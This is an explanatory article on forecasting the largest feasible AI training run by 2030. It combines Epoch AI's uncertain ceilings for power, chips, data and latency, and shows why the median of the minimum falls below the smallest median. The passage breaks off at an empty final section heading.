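# Combining uncertain ceilings when forecasting the largest feasible AI training run

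## What is a ceiling on AI training compute, and why take the smallest?

Training compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses to train an AI model. During a training run, thousands of specialised chips process text, images or other data and gradually adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output), usually over weeks or months. Researchers measure the size of a run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as multiplying two decimal numbers. They write these totals in shorthand, where 2e25 means 2 followed by 25 zeros.

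Developers often don't publish the total, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that maintains a public database of AI models, describes two ways to do this in *Estimation*, the database's methods page. The first is to multiply the number of chips, the running time, each chip's top speed, and utilisation, which is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice (typically 30 to 50% in large runs). For the image model ImageGPT, OpenAI reported about 2,500 days of work on a chip that peaks at 125 trillion FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation, that comes to 8.1e21 FLOP. The second is to count the operations from the model's design, which for most language models gives about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data.

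Two of OpenAI's language models give a sense of scale. GPT-2, from 2019, took around 2e21 FLOP to train and could produce only rudimentary text. GPT-4, from 2023, took around 2e25, which is 10,000 times as much. The GPT-4 figure is uncertain because it rests on secondhand reporting. Epoch AI's database typically labels such estimates "speculative", meaning that the true value could be 31 times higher or lower. The largest run in the database is Grok 4, at about 5e26. A run of GPT-4's size is no longer remarkable. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that a single site could by then complete that many in a month.

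### One developer, two inputs

A training run needs several resources at once. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100s, the Nvidia processor that was the state of the art in mid-2024, and an 85-megawatt grid connection. Epoch AI puts the power demand of one H100 at about 1,700 watts, including cooling and supporting hardware, and its speed at 2e15 FLOP per second, of which a training run might achieve 40%. Over 100 days, all 100,000 chips could perform about 7e26 FLOP (calculated here, like the rest of this example). But 85 megawatts can power only 50,000 of them, which could perform about 3.5e26 FLOP.

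Each of those two numbers is a ceiling: the largest training run that one input would allow if nothing else were scarce. The chip ceiling is 7e26, the power ceiling is 3.5e26, and the developer can train a model of 3.5e26 while half the chips sit idle. Buying another 100,000 chips would achieve nothing. Doubling the grid connection would double the run, and any power beyond that would be useless until more chips arrived. Taking the average of the two ceilings would give about 5e26, a run that this developer cannot power. So the calculation has to be

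largest feasible run = min(power ceiling, chip ceiling, and so on for every scarce input),

and the lowest ceiling, the one that sets the limit, is the binding ceiling.

The rule depends on the assumption that no input can substitute for another. This is close to true for chips and electricity but less certain for data, because a developer short of human writing may be able to use compute to generate synthetic text. A later section covers how that affects the forecast.

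### The 2024 forecast

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., August 2024) applied this rule to the whole frontier of AI development. It started from an earlier Epoch AI analysis, which found that the compute used to train notable models grew about 4.1 times a year from 2010 to May 2024. Growth at the frontier (the ten largest models at any time) was faster, at 5.3 times a year over the whole period, but seemed to have slowed to about 4.2 after 2018. The analysis gave four to five times a year as its recommended summary. As a rough check, the analysts started from GPT-3, at 3e23 FLOP in May 2020, and assumed fourfold growth each year. This gave 1e25 for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out at about 2e25, and 4e25 for December 2023, when Google's Gemini Ultra came out at about 5e25.

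Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing about four times a year until 2030. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta, took 3.8e25 FLOP to train, and six more years of growth at 4.1 times a year would lead to a run of about 2e29 FLOP. That run would exceed GPT-4 in scale by about as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. Epoch AI then estimated how large a run each of four inputs could support by 2030: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data, and latency, the unavoidable delay in calculations that must happen one after another. It concluded that runs of up to 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible, and that power was the input most likely to run short first, followed by chips.

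So the trend leads to 2e29, which is also about the most the ceilings permit. Epoch AI's dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) now puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at five times a year since 2020. Six years of growth at that rate from the same starting point would end near 6e29 (calculated here), three times that limit.

### The statistics in brief

Each of the four ceilings is a range of possible values, and even the narrowest range spans a factor of about 30. A few ideas from statistics are enough to handle this uncertainty.

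Suppose five analysts say how much power one company could gather for a training run in 2030, and their answers are 2, 5, 8, 15 and 45 gigawatts. The median is the middle answer, 8. The mean is 15, because the 45 drags it up. Had the most excitable analyst said 450, the mean would have jumped to 96 and the median would still be 8. (The panel is imaginary, but its lowest, middle and highest answers match Epoch AI's low end, best guess and high end for a run spread over many sites.)

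If we rank a hundred equally likely futures from the smallest ceiling to the largest, the 10th percentile is the value with ten futures below it, the median is the 50th percentile, and the 90th percentile is the value with ten futures above it. An 80% interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th. Epoch AI gives all its ranges in this form, so its hundredfold range for the power ceiling, 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP, implies a 10% chance that the ceiling is below 2e28 and a 10% chance that it is above 2e30.

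These numbers are easier to understand on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1e28 to 1e29 is as long as the step from 1e29 to 1e30. Each tenfold step is an order of magnitude, and growth of five times a year is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The scale also changes where the middle of a range falls. The 80% interval for the chip ceiling is 1e29 to 5e30, and its midpoint is about 2.5e30 on a linear scale but about 7e29 on a logarithmic one. Epoch AI's median for chips is 9e29, which is much closer to the logarithmic midpoint.

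A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows a bell curve, so an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. We can expect a ceiling to have roughly this shape because it is a product of uncertain factors, such as the number of chips, their speed and the months of training. Its logarithm is therefore a sum, and sums of many separate errors tend towards a bell curve. Epoch AI used a more flexible family of curves, the metalog, fitted to its guesses of the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of every input. The lognormal is simpler and fits the chip ceiling tolerably, as the two medians above suggest. A lognormal with the chip interval has a mean about three times its median (calculated here) because a few very large outcomes pull the average up, which is a good reason to use medians throughout.

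Two uncertain quantities are independent if learning one gives you no information about the other. Suppose there is an even chance that the power ceiling turns out above some level and an even chance that the data ceiling does. The chance that both do is one in four if the two are independent and one in two if they always rise and fall together, even though the odds for each ceiling alone are the same in both cases. Epoch AI assumed something in between for several pairs of inputs. For example, it gave growth in data-centre power and growth in chip production a correlation of 0.5, reasoning that a world investing heavily in chips would also invest in power.

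Monte Carlo simulation avoids difficult algebra by having a computer draw a random value for each uncertain input, calculate the result, and repeat this thousands of times. For example, a much simpler version of the real power ceiling model could have three inputs: gigawatts available, efficiency relative to the H100, and run length. The three draws below, worked out here by hand, keep utilisation at 40%.

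| Draw | Power | Efficiency | Run length | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 GW | 3 times H100 | 3 months | 3e28 FLOP |
| 2 | 8 GW | 4 times H100 | 6 months | 2e29 FLOP |
| 3 | 20 GW | 5 times H100 | 9 months | 1e30 FLOP |

With ten thousand draws in place of three, one sorts the last column and reads off the percentiles.

### Two ways to take the smallest

"Take the smallest" has one meaning when the ceilings are known exactly, but at least two when they are uncertain. In a simplified example, power and chips are the only constraints, and there are three equally likely futures. The ceilings are in units of 1e29 FLOP.

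| | Power ceiling | Chip ceiling | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future A | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Future B | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Future C | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Median | 4 | 5 | 2 |

Taking the minimum of the medians means finding the median of each ceiling first, then choosing the smallest. The median power ceiling is 4 and the median chip ceiling is 5, so the forecast is 4e29. Readers do this more or less automatically when given a list of bottlenecks with a central estimate beside each.

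To find the median of the minimum, we take the smallest ceiling in each row, which is the one that binds in that future. This gives 1, 2 and 5, whose median is 2. The forecast is therefore 2e29, half as much from the same six numbers.

A run of 4e29, the minimum of the medians, is feasible in only one of the three futures, because future A has too little power and future B has too few chips. A run of 2e29, the median of the minimum, is feasible in two of the three. If the aim is to name a size that is about as likely as not to be feasible, the median of the minimum is the right forecast. The minimum of the medians is too high here because it takes the median of each ceiling separately, which ignores the possibility that one input is scarce while the other is plentiful.

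The result depends on how the values are paired. If we reorder the chip column so that scarce power goes with scarce chips, without changing any of the numbers, the futures become 1 and 2, 4 and 5, 9 and 8. The lower values are then 1, 4 and 8, their median is 4, and the two procedures agree. To estimate the median of the minimum, a forecaster therefore needs a view on how the ceilings move together as well as a range for each. Later sections cover how large the gap gets with realistic ranges.

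Epoch AI's model can do the calculation separately for each possible future. Its power estimate already takes a minimum, because a run spread across many data centres needs both electricity and enough bandwidth between the sites. A note to the estimate calls this step a "distributional minimum". But the headline result appears in the prose as a single round figure, 2e29, with no indication of which statistic it is.

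### What developers could train and what they will

A ceiling is the largest run that somebody could train. Whether anybody will train one that large depends on money and expected returns, which Epoch AI mostly set aside. It estimated that the chips for a run of 2e29 would cost around $200 billion if the run lasted three months, or about half that if it lasted six. It thought spending on this scale was at least plausible, but left a proper analysis of investment out of scope. So a largest run of 2e28 in 2030 would not by itself refute the forecast, because developers might have had the power and chips for a larger run and decided not to pay for it.

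The two questions are not fully separate, because some of the assumptions behind the ceilings are also about choices. The clearest example is run length, which Epoch AI assumed would be two to nine months. A three-year run is physically possible and would raise the power and chip ceilings several times over, but its developer would be stuck with ageing methods while competitors adopted better ones. The assumption matters because longer training accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to a separate Epoch AI analysis. The forecast also assumes that the best-supplied company can put about a quarter of the available AI capacity behind one run, and that power supply grows no faster than utilities and independent analysts expect, even though new gas plants looked affordable compared with the chips they would power. "Feasible" therefore roughly means feasible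 for one rich company in a competitive industry, without an emergency building programme.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 follow-up that Google DeepMind commissioned, says that compute can stay on its exponential trend until 2030 as long as investment keeps growing. The largest models would then use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025.

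## Where do the four ceilings for 2030 come from?

For power and chips, Epoch AI estimated how much would exist in 2030, took the share that one developer could use for a single run, and converted that share into FLOP. The data and latency ceilings come from formulas that link a model's size to the data it needs and the time it takes to train. They need a different method because training on web data doesn't use it up and money alone won't remove a delay.

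### Power

US data centres drew a little over 20 gigawatts (GW) on average in 2024, but they rarely run at full capacity. Dominion, the main electricity supplier to the data centres of Northern Virginia, has said that those centres use about 60% of their capacity, and experts whom Epoch AI consulted put the national figure at 40 to 50%. These percentages imply a total US capacity between 33 and 50 GW, and Epoch AI took 40 GW as its central estimate.

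Utilities and analysts forecast growth of 10 to 30% a year. At 15%, 40 GW becomes about 90 GW by 2030. But ordinary web and cloud services already occupied about 37 of the 40 GW, and at 8% growth a year they would need about 60 GW by 2030, leaving about 30 GW for AI.

The AI figure is therefore a small difference between two large numbers, so modest changes in the growth rate change it a lot. The table below keeps ordinary services at 8% growth and varies only the total (calculated here).

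| Growth of all US data centres | Total in 2030 | Left for AI | One run's share (26%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% a year | 71 GW | 12 GW | 3 GW |
| 15% a year | 93 GW | 34 GW | 9 GW |
| 20% a year | 119 GW | 61 GW | 16 GW |
| 30% a year | 193 GW | 134 GW | 35 GW |

Epoch AI's rounded version of the 15% row is 30 GW for AI and 8 GW for one run.

The 26% share is the product of two guesses. Google had the largest stock of AI chips at the start of 2024, equivalent to between 400,000 and 1.4 million H100s out of 1.5 to 3.5 million worldwide, so Epoch AI gave the best-supplied company a 33% share. It then assumed that this company could use 80% of its capacity for one run. The 80% comes from a scenario in which a developer uses equal amounts of compute for training and for serving its models in 2029, then quadruples its training compute in 2030. If serving the 2029 models still takes the same amount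 of compute, training gets four of every five units.

At 1,700 watts per H100, 8 GW would power 4.7 million chips. Epoch AI expected energy efficiency to keep improving by 28% a year, or about fourfold by 2030, so the same power would run the equivalent of 19 million H100s. At 2e15 FLOP per second each and 40% utilisation, they would perform about 2.4e29 FLOP in six months (calculated here). Epoch AI's simulation, which also varies the run length, the growth rates and the share, gives 80% intervals of 2 to 45 GW and 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP.

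Continuing the trend in training compute would take most of that 8 GW. Training Llama 3.1 405B used 16,000 H100s and about 27 MW. A run of 2e29 FLOP would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected better chips, lower-precision arithmetic and longer runs to make it 24 times more power-efficient, so it would need about 6 GW.

Epoch AI thought a single campus was unlikely to supply 8 GW. It considered 1 to 5 GW plausible, enough for 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP, so a larger run would have to span several campuses. Each site can process its own part of a batch (the group of tokens a model works through before it adjusts its parameters), but the sites then have to exchange results. With one 2024 network switch per site, handling 51 terabits a second, exchanging the updates for a model of 16 trillion parameters would take about five seconds, which would limit a 300-day run to 3e28 FLOP. But sites can install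 many switches, and switches get 1.4 to 1.6 times faster every year. Epoch AI therefore estimated links of 4 to 20 petabits (thousands of terabits) a second by 2030, enough for 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. Distance limits the run less than bandwidth does. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre joining the main US hubs, and that delay would still allow about 6e31 FLOP.

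*Scaling Intelligence*, a later white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, forecasts power demand. It estimates that the largest run in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW (an 80% interval). The power needed for the largest runs had grown 2.2 times a year and had passed 100 MW. The white paper projects growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, because compute should keep growing four to five times a year while runs stop getting much longer. It does not model whether the grid can deliver that much power, and Epoch AI cautions that the upper end may not be feasible. So 4 to 16 GW can't replace the 2 to 45 GW in the 2024 report, which estimates supply. Together, the two ranges suggest that developers in 2030 will want about as much power as the 2024 report projected would be available to them.

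Supply seems to be growing faster than that report assumed. In its central case, AI data centres grow 47% a year from 3 GW at the end of 2023, which gives 6.5 GW by the end of 2025 (calculated here). The Decoder (2026), in *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, reported in January that the AI chips sold worldwide so far required over 10 GW. If that figure covers only the chips, as its size suggests, the total is nearer 25 GW, because Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to include the equipment around them. The US share in *Scaling Intelligence* is half, or about 12 GW, which is nearly twice the 6.5 GW implied by the 2024 report (calculated here), though some of the chips had probably not yet been installed.

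*Scaling Intelligence* also considers more than 50 GW of US AI capacity plausible by 2030, compared with 30 GW in the 2024 report. A 26% share of 50 GW would be 13 GW, or about 4e29 FLOP on the earlier assumptions (calculated here). But the 50 GW figure is partly extrapolated from chip production and capital spending, so it assumes that electricity will be available wherever the chips are installed.

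Individual sites are better evidence, since analysts can check them against satellite images and permits. According to Epoch AI (2026), the largest site running in November 2026 was New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, with 1,037 MW of IT power (the power that reaches the computers). Colossus 2, owned by SpaceXAI, had 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had 824 MW. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had named five sites likely to pass 1 GW of total power between January and July 2026. With 20% added for cooling and distribution, New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had passed 1 GW by November, and Abilene was at about 1 GW (calculated here). Schedules therefore slip, but by months. Among the sites in the hub's database, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW ranges from 1 to 3.6 years.

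OpenAI is one of the users of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, planned at 2,263 MW for 2028, and is due to use a Stargate site in New Mexico, planned at 1,750 MW for the same year. Together with Abilene at its present size, these sites would provide about 4.8 GW of IT power, or 5.8 GW with overheads (calculated here), although Microsoft will use some of Fairwater. This is nearly three times the 2 GW at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, two years before 2030. Unless several of these projects fail, or the sites turn out not to work together on one run, the bottom of that range is now too low.

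Chips have also become more efficient than the 2024 model assumed. Epoch AI gives a doubling time of ten months for the record power capacity at a single site (*AI data centers*) and seven months for the record computing capacity. These rates imply that computing per watt grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year (calculated here), which agrees with the 40% a year that *Scaling Intelligence* gives for leading AI chips. Six years at 40% would make chips 7.5 times more efficient instead of 4.4 times, raising the power ceiling by a further 70%. The 2024 report also assumed that developers would train in 8-bit arithmetic by 2030, which doubles an H100's speed compared with 16-bit. Epoch AI now understands that major labs already widely use 8-bit formats for training.

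### Chips

An AI chip consists of processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory that a packaging plant joins into one unit. In 2024, packaging and memory were scarce, but processor silicon was not. One wafer, the silicon disc from which a factory cuts dies, yields about 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so even 2 million H100s would take only about 5% of the relevant production line at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them.

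TSMC's packaging capacity was on course to more than double in 2024, from about 15,000 to 34,000 wafers a month, and the company planned 60% annual growth through 2026. One analyst firm expected memory volumes to grow 45% a year. TSMC's forecast of demand for AI servers implied that chip volume would grow about 35% a year after price rises, and AMD's implied about 60%. Epoch AI estimated that the number of chips would grow 30 to 100% a year and that each year's chips would be 44% faster than the last.

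The published figure can be roughly reconstructed by starting from 2 million H100s in 2024 and assuming that the number of chips grows 60% a year. With the 44% gain in speed, the computing capacity sold multiplies by about 2.3 each year. The accumulated stock would reach about 230 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2029 and 530 million at the end of 2030, and a 26% share of it would be 60 million or 140 million (calculated here). Epoch AI's median for one run is between the two, at 100 million. Those chips would need a little over four months to perform 9e29 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The 80% interval is 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, or 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP. If TSMC devoted all of its most advanced production to AI chips until 2030, which Epoch AI considered only as an upper bound, the range would be 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP.

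Actual production is ahead of this path. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026. The reconstruction above gives about 9 million for the end of 2025, including chips that existed before 2024 (calculated here). The stock tripled during 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the capacity installed that year was 2.7 times that of the year before.

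Growth has still slowed since 2023. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that quarterly additions of computing capacity had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with about 6 times in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin generation ships in volume. Epoch AI had earlier estimated, from January 2026 data, that total capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. Because that estimate includes the 2023 surge and measures total capacity instead of quarterly additions, the change from 3.3 to 2.5 overstates the slowdown.

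Even if annual chip additions grow 2.5 times a year, that is more than the 2024 median requires. If one run can use 26% of the world's stock, a run with 100 million H100-equivalents implies a stock of about 385 million. Additions were roughly 10 million in 2025, and would have to grow 2.1 times a year to reach that stock by the end of 2029, or 1.8 times a year to reach it by the end of 2030. At 2.5 times a year, the stock would be about 650 million at the end of 2029 and 1.6 billion at the end of 2030 (all calculated here). It's doubtful that this pace can last that long, but the chip ceiling has moved up.

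Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not processor dies, limited the output of AI chips in 2025, according to a March 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI had identified the same bottleneck in 2024. Other chip designers depend on the same suppliers, but they are growing quickly too. Shipments from Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page.

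However, the evidence on how much of a developer's capacity one run can use suggests lower ceilings. *Scaling Intelligence* describes AI power use as split about equally between training, experiments and serving models. If a developer could use only a third of its capacity for its largest run, instead of 80%, the chip and power ceilings would both fall by more than half (calculated here). The average split understates what one run can use, because a company can concentrate its chips for a few months. But the pressure to serve customers is increasing. A May 2026 analysis by Epoch AI found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Another Epoch AI analysis found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so none of them was close to the 33% assumed for the leader in the 2024 model. Google might have been,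 and OpenAI and Anthropic are increasing their compute faster than the rest of the industry.

### Data

The data ceiling starts from a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling, after the 2022 DeepMind work that established it. For a given amount of compute, a language model does best with about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so with D tokens and N parameters

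compute = 6 × D × N, and N = D / 20, so compute = 0.3 × D².

Doubling the data therefore quadruples the compute a developer can use effectively, because twice the data justifies a model twice as large, and the larger model has to process all of the data.

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text after removing duplicates, roughly 30 times the size of the largest known training set. If text were the only training data, the data ceiling would be 0.3 times the square of 500 trillion, or 7.5e28 FLOP, which is below the central estimates for power and chips.

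Images and video raise the data ceiling. The internet has around 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. Epoch AI found methods that implied an image is worth anywhere from 2 to 290 text tokens, and chose 22 as a central guess for an image or a second of video. At that rate, images and video add about 400 trillion tokens, nearly as much as all the text. Audio adds perhaps 50 to 100 trillion more.

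The stock of text should grow by about 50% by 2030. Developers discard much of the web as low quality, but they can train on the rest several times. Epoch AI's central case assumes a fivefold loss to filtering and five passes over the remaining text, so these two adjustments cancel out.

Epoch AI illustrates the high end with 2 quadrillion tokens of text plus a combined 40 trillion images and seconds of video at 100 tokens each, for a total of 6 quadrillion tokens. If that stock doubles by 2030, filtering removes 80% of it, and the model makes ten passes over the rest, the effective supply is a little over 20 quadrillion tokens.

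The published range is 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion effective tokens, a factor of 50. Compute depends on the square of the token count, so the range in FLOP spans a factor of 2,500. On a logarithmic scale, the data ceiling is therefore exactly twice as uncertain as the token count. Epoch AI gives a slightly wider compute range of 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP. Its ends correspond to the 450 trillion and 23 quadrillion tokens given elsewhere in the same report, and rounding accounts for the remaining difference.

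No other ceiling magnifies its main input like this. Doubling the power doubles the FLOP, and the same is true of chips. To narrow the data interval, a forecaster would do best to start with the value of an image, where the plausible range spans a factor of 145.

Developers can depart from the recommended 20 tokens per parameter. Training a larger model on the same data gives less improvement per FLOP but allows a much larger run. Epoch AI noted that one version of the scaling law permits a run up to 3,000 times larger before the return on extra compute falls tenfold. Mixture-of-experts models can instead lower the data ceiling. They use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so each token takes less compute, and the data might run out at a tenth of the compute or even sooner. Epoch AI left both effects out of its range, along with synthetic data.

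Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score, makes the formula even less reliable as a limit. The 0.3 × D² rule describes pretraining, the first phase, when the model learns from a large body of existing data. In reinforcement learning, the model generates most of the text itself, so the compute doesn't draw on the web in the way the formula assumes. *Scaling Intelligence* forecasts that reasoning models trained this way will keep pushing compute up. The more of a 2030 run's compute goes to reinforcement learning, the less this ceiling constrains the run.

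### Latency

Some parts of training have to happen one after another. A model is a stack of layers, and the chips can't start on one layer until they have finished the previous one. They also can't begin a new batch until they have updated the parameters using the previous one. Adding chips speeds up the arithmetic for each batch, but every batch still takes some minimum time, and a large enough run has so many batches that these minimum times alone would use up the months available.

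Epoch AI based its estimate on work by Ege Erdil, an Epoch researcher, and David Schneider-Joseph. They measured an overhead of about 4.5 microseconds to start a matrix multiplication, the basic operation in these models, on an Nvidia A100. Passing the results between chips in one server takes another 9.2 microseconds. Each layer needs four multiplications as data moves forward and four more as corrections move back, so these delays add up to at least 110 microseconds per layer for each batch.

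Assume that each batch contains 60 million tokens, rumoured to be GPT-4's largest batch size, and that each layer takes 120 microseconds, rounded up. A model of 700 trillion parameters needs 1.4e16 tokens under the 20-to-1 rule, or about 230 million batches. It has around 900 layers under Epoch AI's assumption about how depth grows with size. Multiplying batches, layers and time per layer gives a little over nine months (calculated here), the longest run Epoch AI considered. Training the model takes about 6e31 FLOP.

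That calculation assumes that the chips sharing a multiplication are all in one server. In a cluster large enough for such a run, they would be spread across servers, and messages between servers raise the delay to about 400 microseconds per layer, which lowers the limit to 7e30. Larger batches would raise the limit because they reduce the number of steps, but beyond a critical batch size, extra tokens add little to the model's learning. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conjecture that this size grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters. Under that assumption, Epoch AI's interval is 3e30 to 1e32, which is the narrowest of the four and has by far the highest lower bound.

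This ceiling is also the one that hardware progress raises least. Epoch AI's article *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* identifies latency as the aspect of AI hardware that has improved most slowly since 2017.

### Moving data inside a cluster

The same article gives a much lower number, which is not among the four ceilings. According to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, training runs larger than about 2e28 FLOP cannot use 2024 hardware efficiently if they have to finish in three months. This figure is a tenth of Epoch AI's headline forecast and equal to the bottom of its range for power.

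The problem is the time chips spend fetching numbers instead of calculating with them. Multiplying two square matrices with d rows takes about 2d³ operations but only about 3d² reads and writes to memory. For a large matrix, the arithmetic takes far longer than the memory traffic, and programmers can overlap the two. If the matrix is split into smaller pieces, the arithmetic shrinks faster than the traffic, until the chip spends most of its time waiting for data.

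Larger runs force developers to divide each batch into smaller pieces. Total compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, while the arithmetic in one batch grows only roughly in proportion to that number. A run of fixed length therefore needs many more chips to share a batch that has grown much less, and the chips have to exchange partial results more often. Epoch AI's 2024 article reports that 2e28 FLOP corresponds to a model of about 15 trillion parameters, and that developers would reach that scale about three years after publication at historical growth rates. The H100 calculates faster than the older A100, but its memory and connections did not speed up as much, so its largest efficient run is smaller.

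Epoch AI forecast 2e29 because training past 2e28 gets slower and more expensive but remains possible. In the same analysis, latency doesn't make a three-month run impossible at any price until 2e31. The efficiency limit also depends heavily on batch size. In a 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues found that useful batches grow with roughly the square root of the amount of training data, faster than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph had assumed. Substituting that result moves the loss of efficiency from 2e28 to around 3e30, beyond any run in Epoch AI's central forecast. A run longer than three months also needs fewer chips, which reduces the problem.

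Still, the limit affects the two lowest ceilings, power and chips, which both assume that chips reach a set fraction of their top speed (40% in the examples above). If poor data movement cut that to 20%, both ceilings would halve (calculated here). It makes more sense to treat this as uncertainty about utilisation than to add a fifth ceiling at 2e28. The 2024 report includes a note that memory access would probably become the limit before latency on current hardware, but it doesn't estimate the memory limit separately.

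Memory and communication between chips, where hardware fell behind, may be improving. According to a November 2026 finding on Epoch AI's page, raw 8-bit computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 over a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 over the same year. The second figure uses an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page. The extra growth therefore probably comes from those features, which also limit large training runs. This is only indirect evidence about training, because the index measures how well chips run finished models.

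### Does the order still hold?

Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second. The table gives three values from each ceiling's range. The middle value for chips is Epoch AI's median, and the other middle values are logarithmic midpoints calculated here.

| Ceiling | 10th percentile | Middle | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 2e28 | 2e29 | 2e30 |
| Chips | 1e29 | 9e29 | 5e30 |
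| Data | 6e28 | 3e30 | 2e32 |
| Latency | 3e30 | 2e31 | 1e32 |

The power ceiling is the lowest in every column, but the order of the other three changes because the data range is so wide. The data ceiling is below the chip ceiling at the 10th percentile and above even the latency ceiling at the 90th. The table therefore doesn't show a fixed order in which developers will reach the ceilings.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 raises the two lowest ceilings, power and chips. With the later figures of 13 GW for one run and faster gains in efficiency, the middle of the power range would rise from 2e29 to around 7e29. If chip output grows by a factor of 2.5 a year until the end of 2029, the middle of the chip range would be around 1.5e30 (both calculated here, with the 26% share unchanged). The power ceiling is still lower, but only by a factor of about two, down from four or five.

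The 100 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's median chip forecast would draw about 42 GW at the efficiency it assumed for 2030, and about 23 GW if efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year (calculated here). Both exceed the 13 GW that one developer might secure for a run. Chip factories could therefore support a larger run than the grid could, unless power plants and grid connections grow faster than even the later estimates suggest.

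Data is the input most likely to change this order. The middle of its range, 3e30, is well above the figure for power, but it assumes models that use all their parameters on every token. If the tenfold reduction for mixture-of-experts models applies in full, the middle of the range falls to 3e29, below the updated figure for power.

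## Why is the minimum usually lower than the smallest median?

The median of the minimum is usually lower than the smallest median and can never be higher. In the three-future example, it was half as large. Power is the lowest ceiling throughout that table, and the middle of its range, 2e29 FLOP, is only the smallest median. That figure is therefore probably too high as a central forecast, even though the numbers for chips, data and latency are higher.

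### The two inequalities

Call the smallest median m, and suppose it belongs to power, so that the power ceiling is above m in half of all futures. The lowest ceiling in any future can't be higher than the power ceiling, because power is one of the candidates. So whenever the lowest ceiling is above m, the power ceiling must be above m too. That happens in only half of all futures, so the lowest ceiling is above m in half of them at most, and its median is m or less. With P for probability,

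P(minimum > m) ≤ P(power ceiling > m) = 1/2.

The argument holds for distributions of any shape, however the ceilings move together. The two sides are equal only if the chip, data and latency ceilings are all above m in every future where the power ceiling is above m, as in the earlier reordered example, where scarce power always went with scarce chips. Otherwise, some futures have enough power but too little of something else, which lowers the median of the minimum.

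The same reasoning applies to any other percentile, so the 10th and 90th percentiles of the minimum can't exceed the smallest 10th and 90th percentiles among the individual ceilings. Taking the forecast's range directly from the power row would therefore make both ends too high or, at best, exactly right.

Averages obey a matching rule:

average of the minimum ≤ minimum of the averages.

In the earlier example, power took the values 1, 4 and 9 and chips took 8, 2 and 5. Their averages are 4.7 and 5, but the lower value in each pair (1, 2 and 5) averages only 2.7. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. If a function's graph bends downwards, the average of its values is never more than its value at the average. The minimum is such a function. If the chip ceiling is 5, lowering the power ceiling from 5 to 3 shrinks the run by 2, but raising it from 5 to 7 adds nothing. A bad surprise about power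 therefore shrinks the run more than an equally large good surprise enlarges it.

*Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem* (Van Slyke, 1963) makes the same point about project schedules. It uses a general result from linear programming, the branch of mathematics that finds the best value of a quantity subject to limits. If the limits are uncertain and the planner replaces each one with its average, the answer is always too optimistic. Finding the largest run that fits under four ceilings is a small problem of this kind.

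The inequality for averages means only that the average of the minimum is no higher than the smallest average. With ceilings this skewed, the arithmetic average of the minimum can be higher than the smallest median (about 2.6e29 against 2e29 in the example below).

### Multiplying the chances

The inequalities give the direction of the error. To find its size, start from the fact that the minimum clears a level only if every ceiling clears it. If the ceilings are independent, the chance of that is the product of the separate chances:

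P(minimum > L) = P(power > L) × P(chips > L) × P(data > L) × P(latency > L).

The same rule applies to schedules. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, gives the example of a building that can open only after both an electrical test and a plumbing test. If each test has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%. Adding a heating test with the same odds lowers the chance to 22%. The opening will probably be late even though each test will probably finish on time.

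If four independent ceilings all had a median of 2e29, the chance that all four exceed 2e29 would be one half to the fourth power, or one in sixteen. For a training run to have an even chance of being feasible, it would have to be small enough that each ceiling has an 84% chance of exceeding it, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about one half. The median of the minimum would therefore be the 16th percentile of each individual ceiling.

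Real ceilings have different medians and widths, but the median of their minimum is still the level at which the probabilities of each ceiling exceeding it multiply to one half. Multiplying them treats the ceilings as independent, which is a simplification because power and chips are probably somewhat correlated.

### The four ceilings combined

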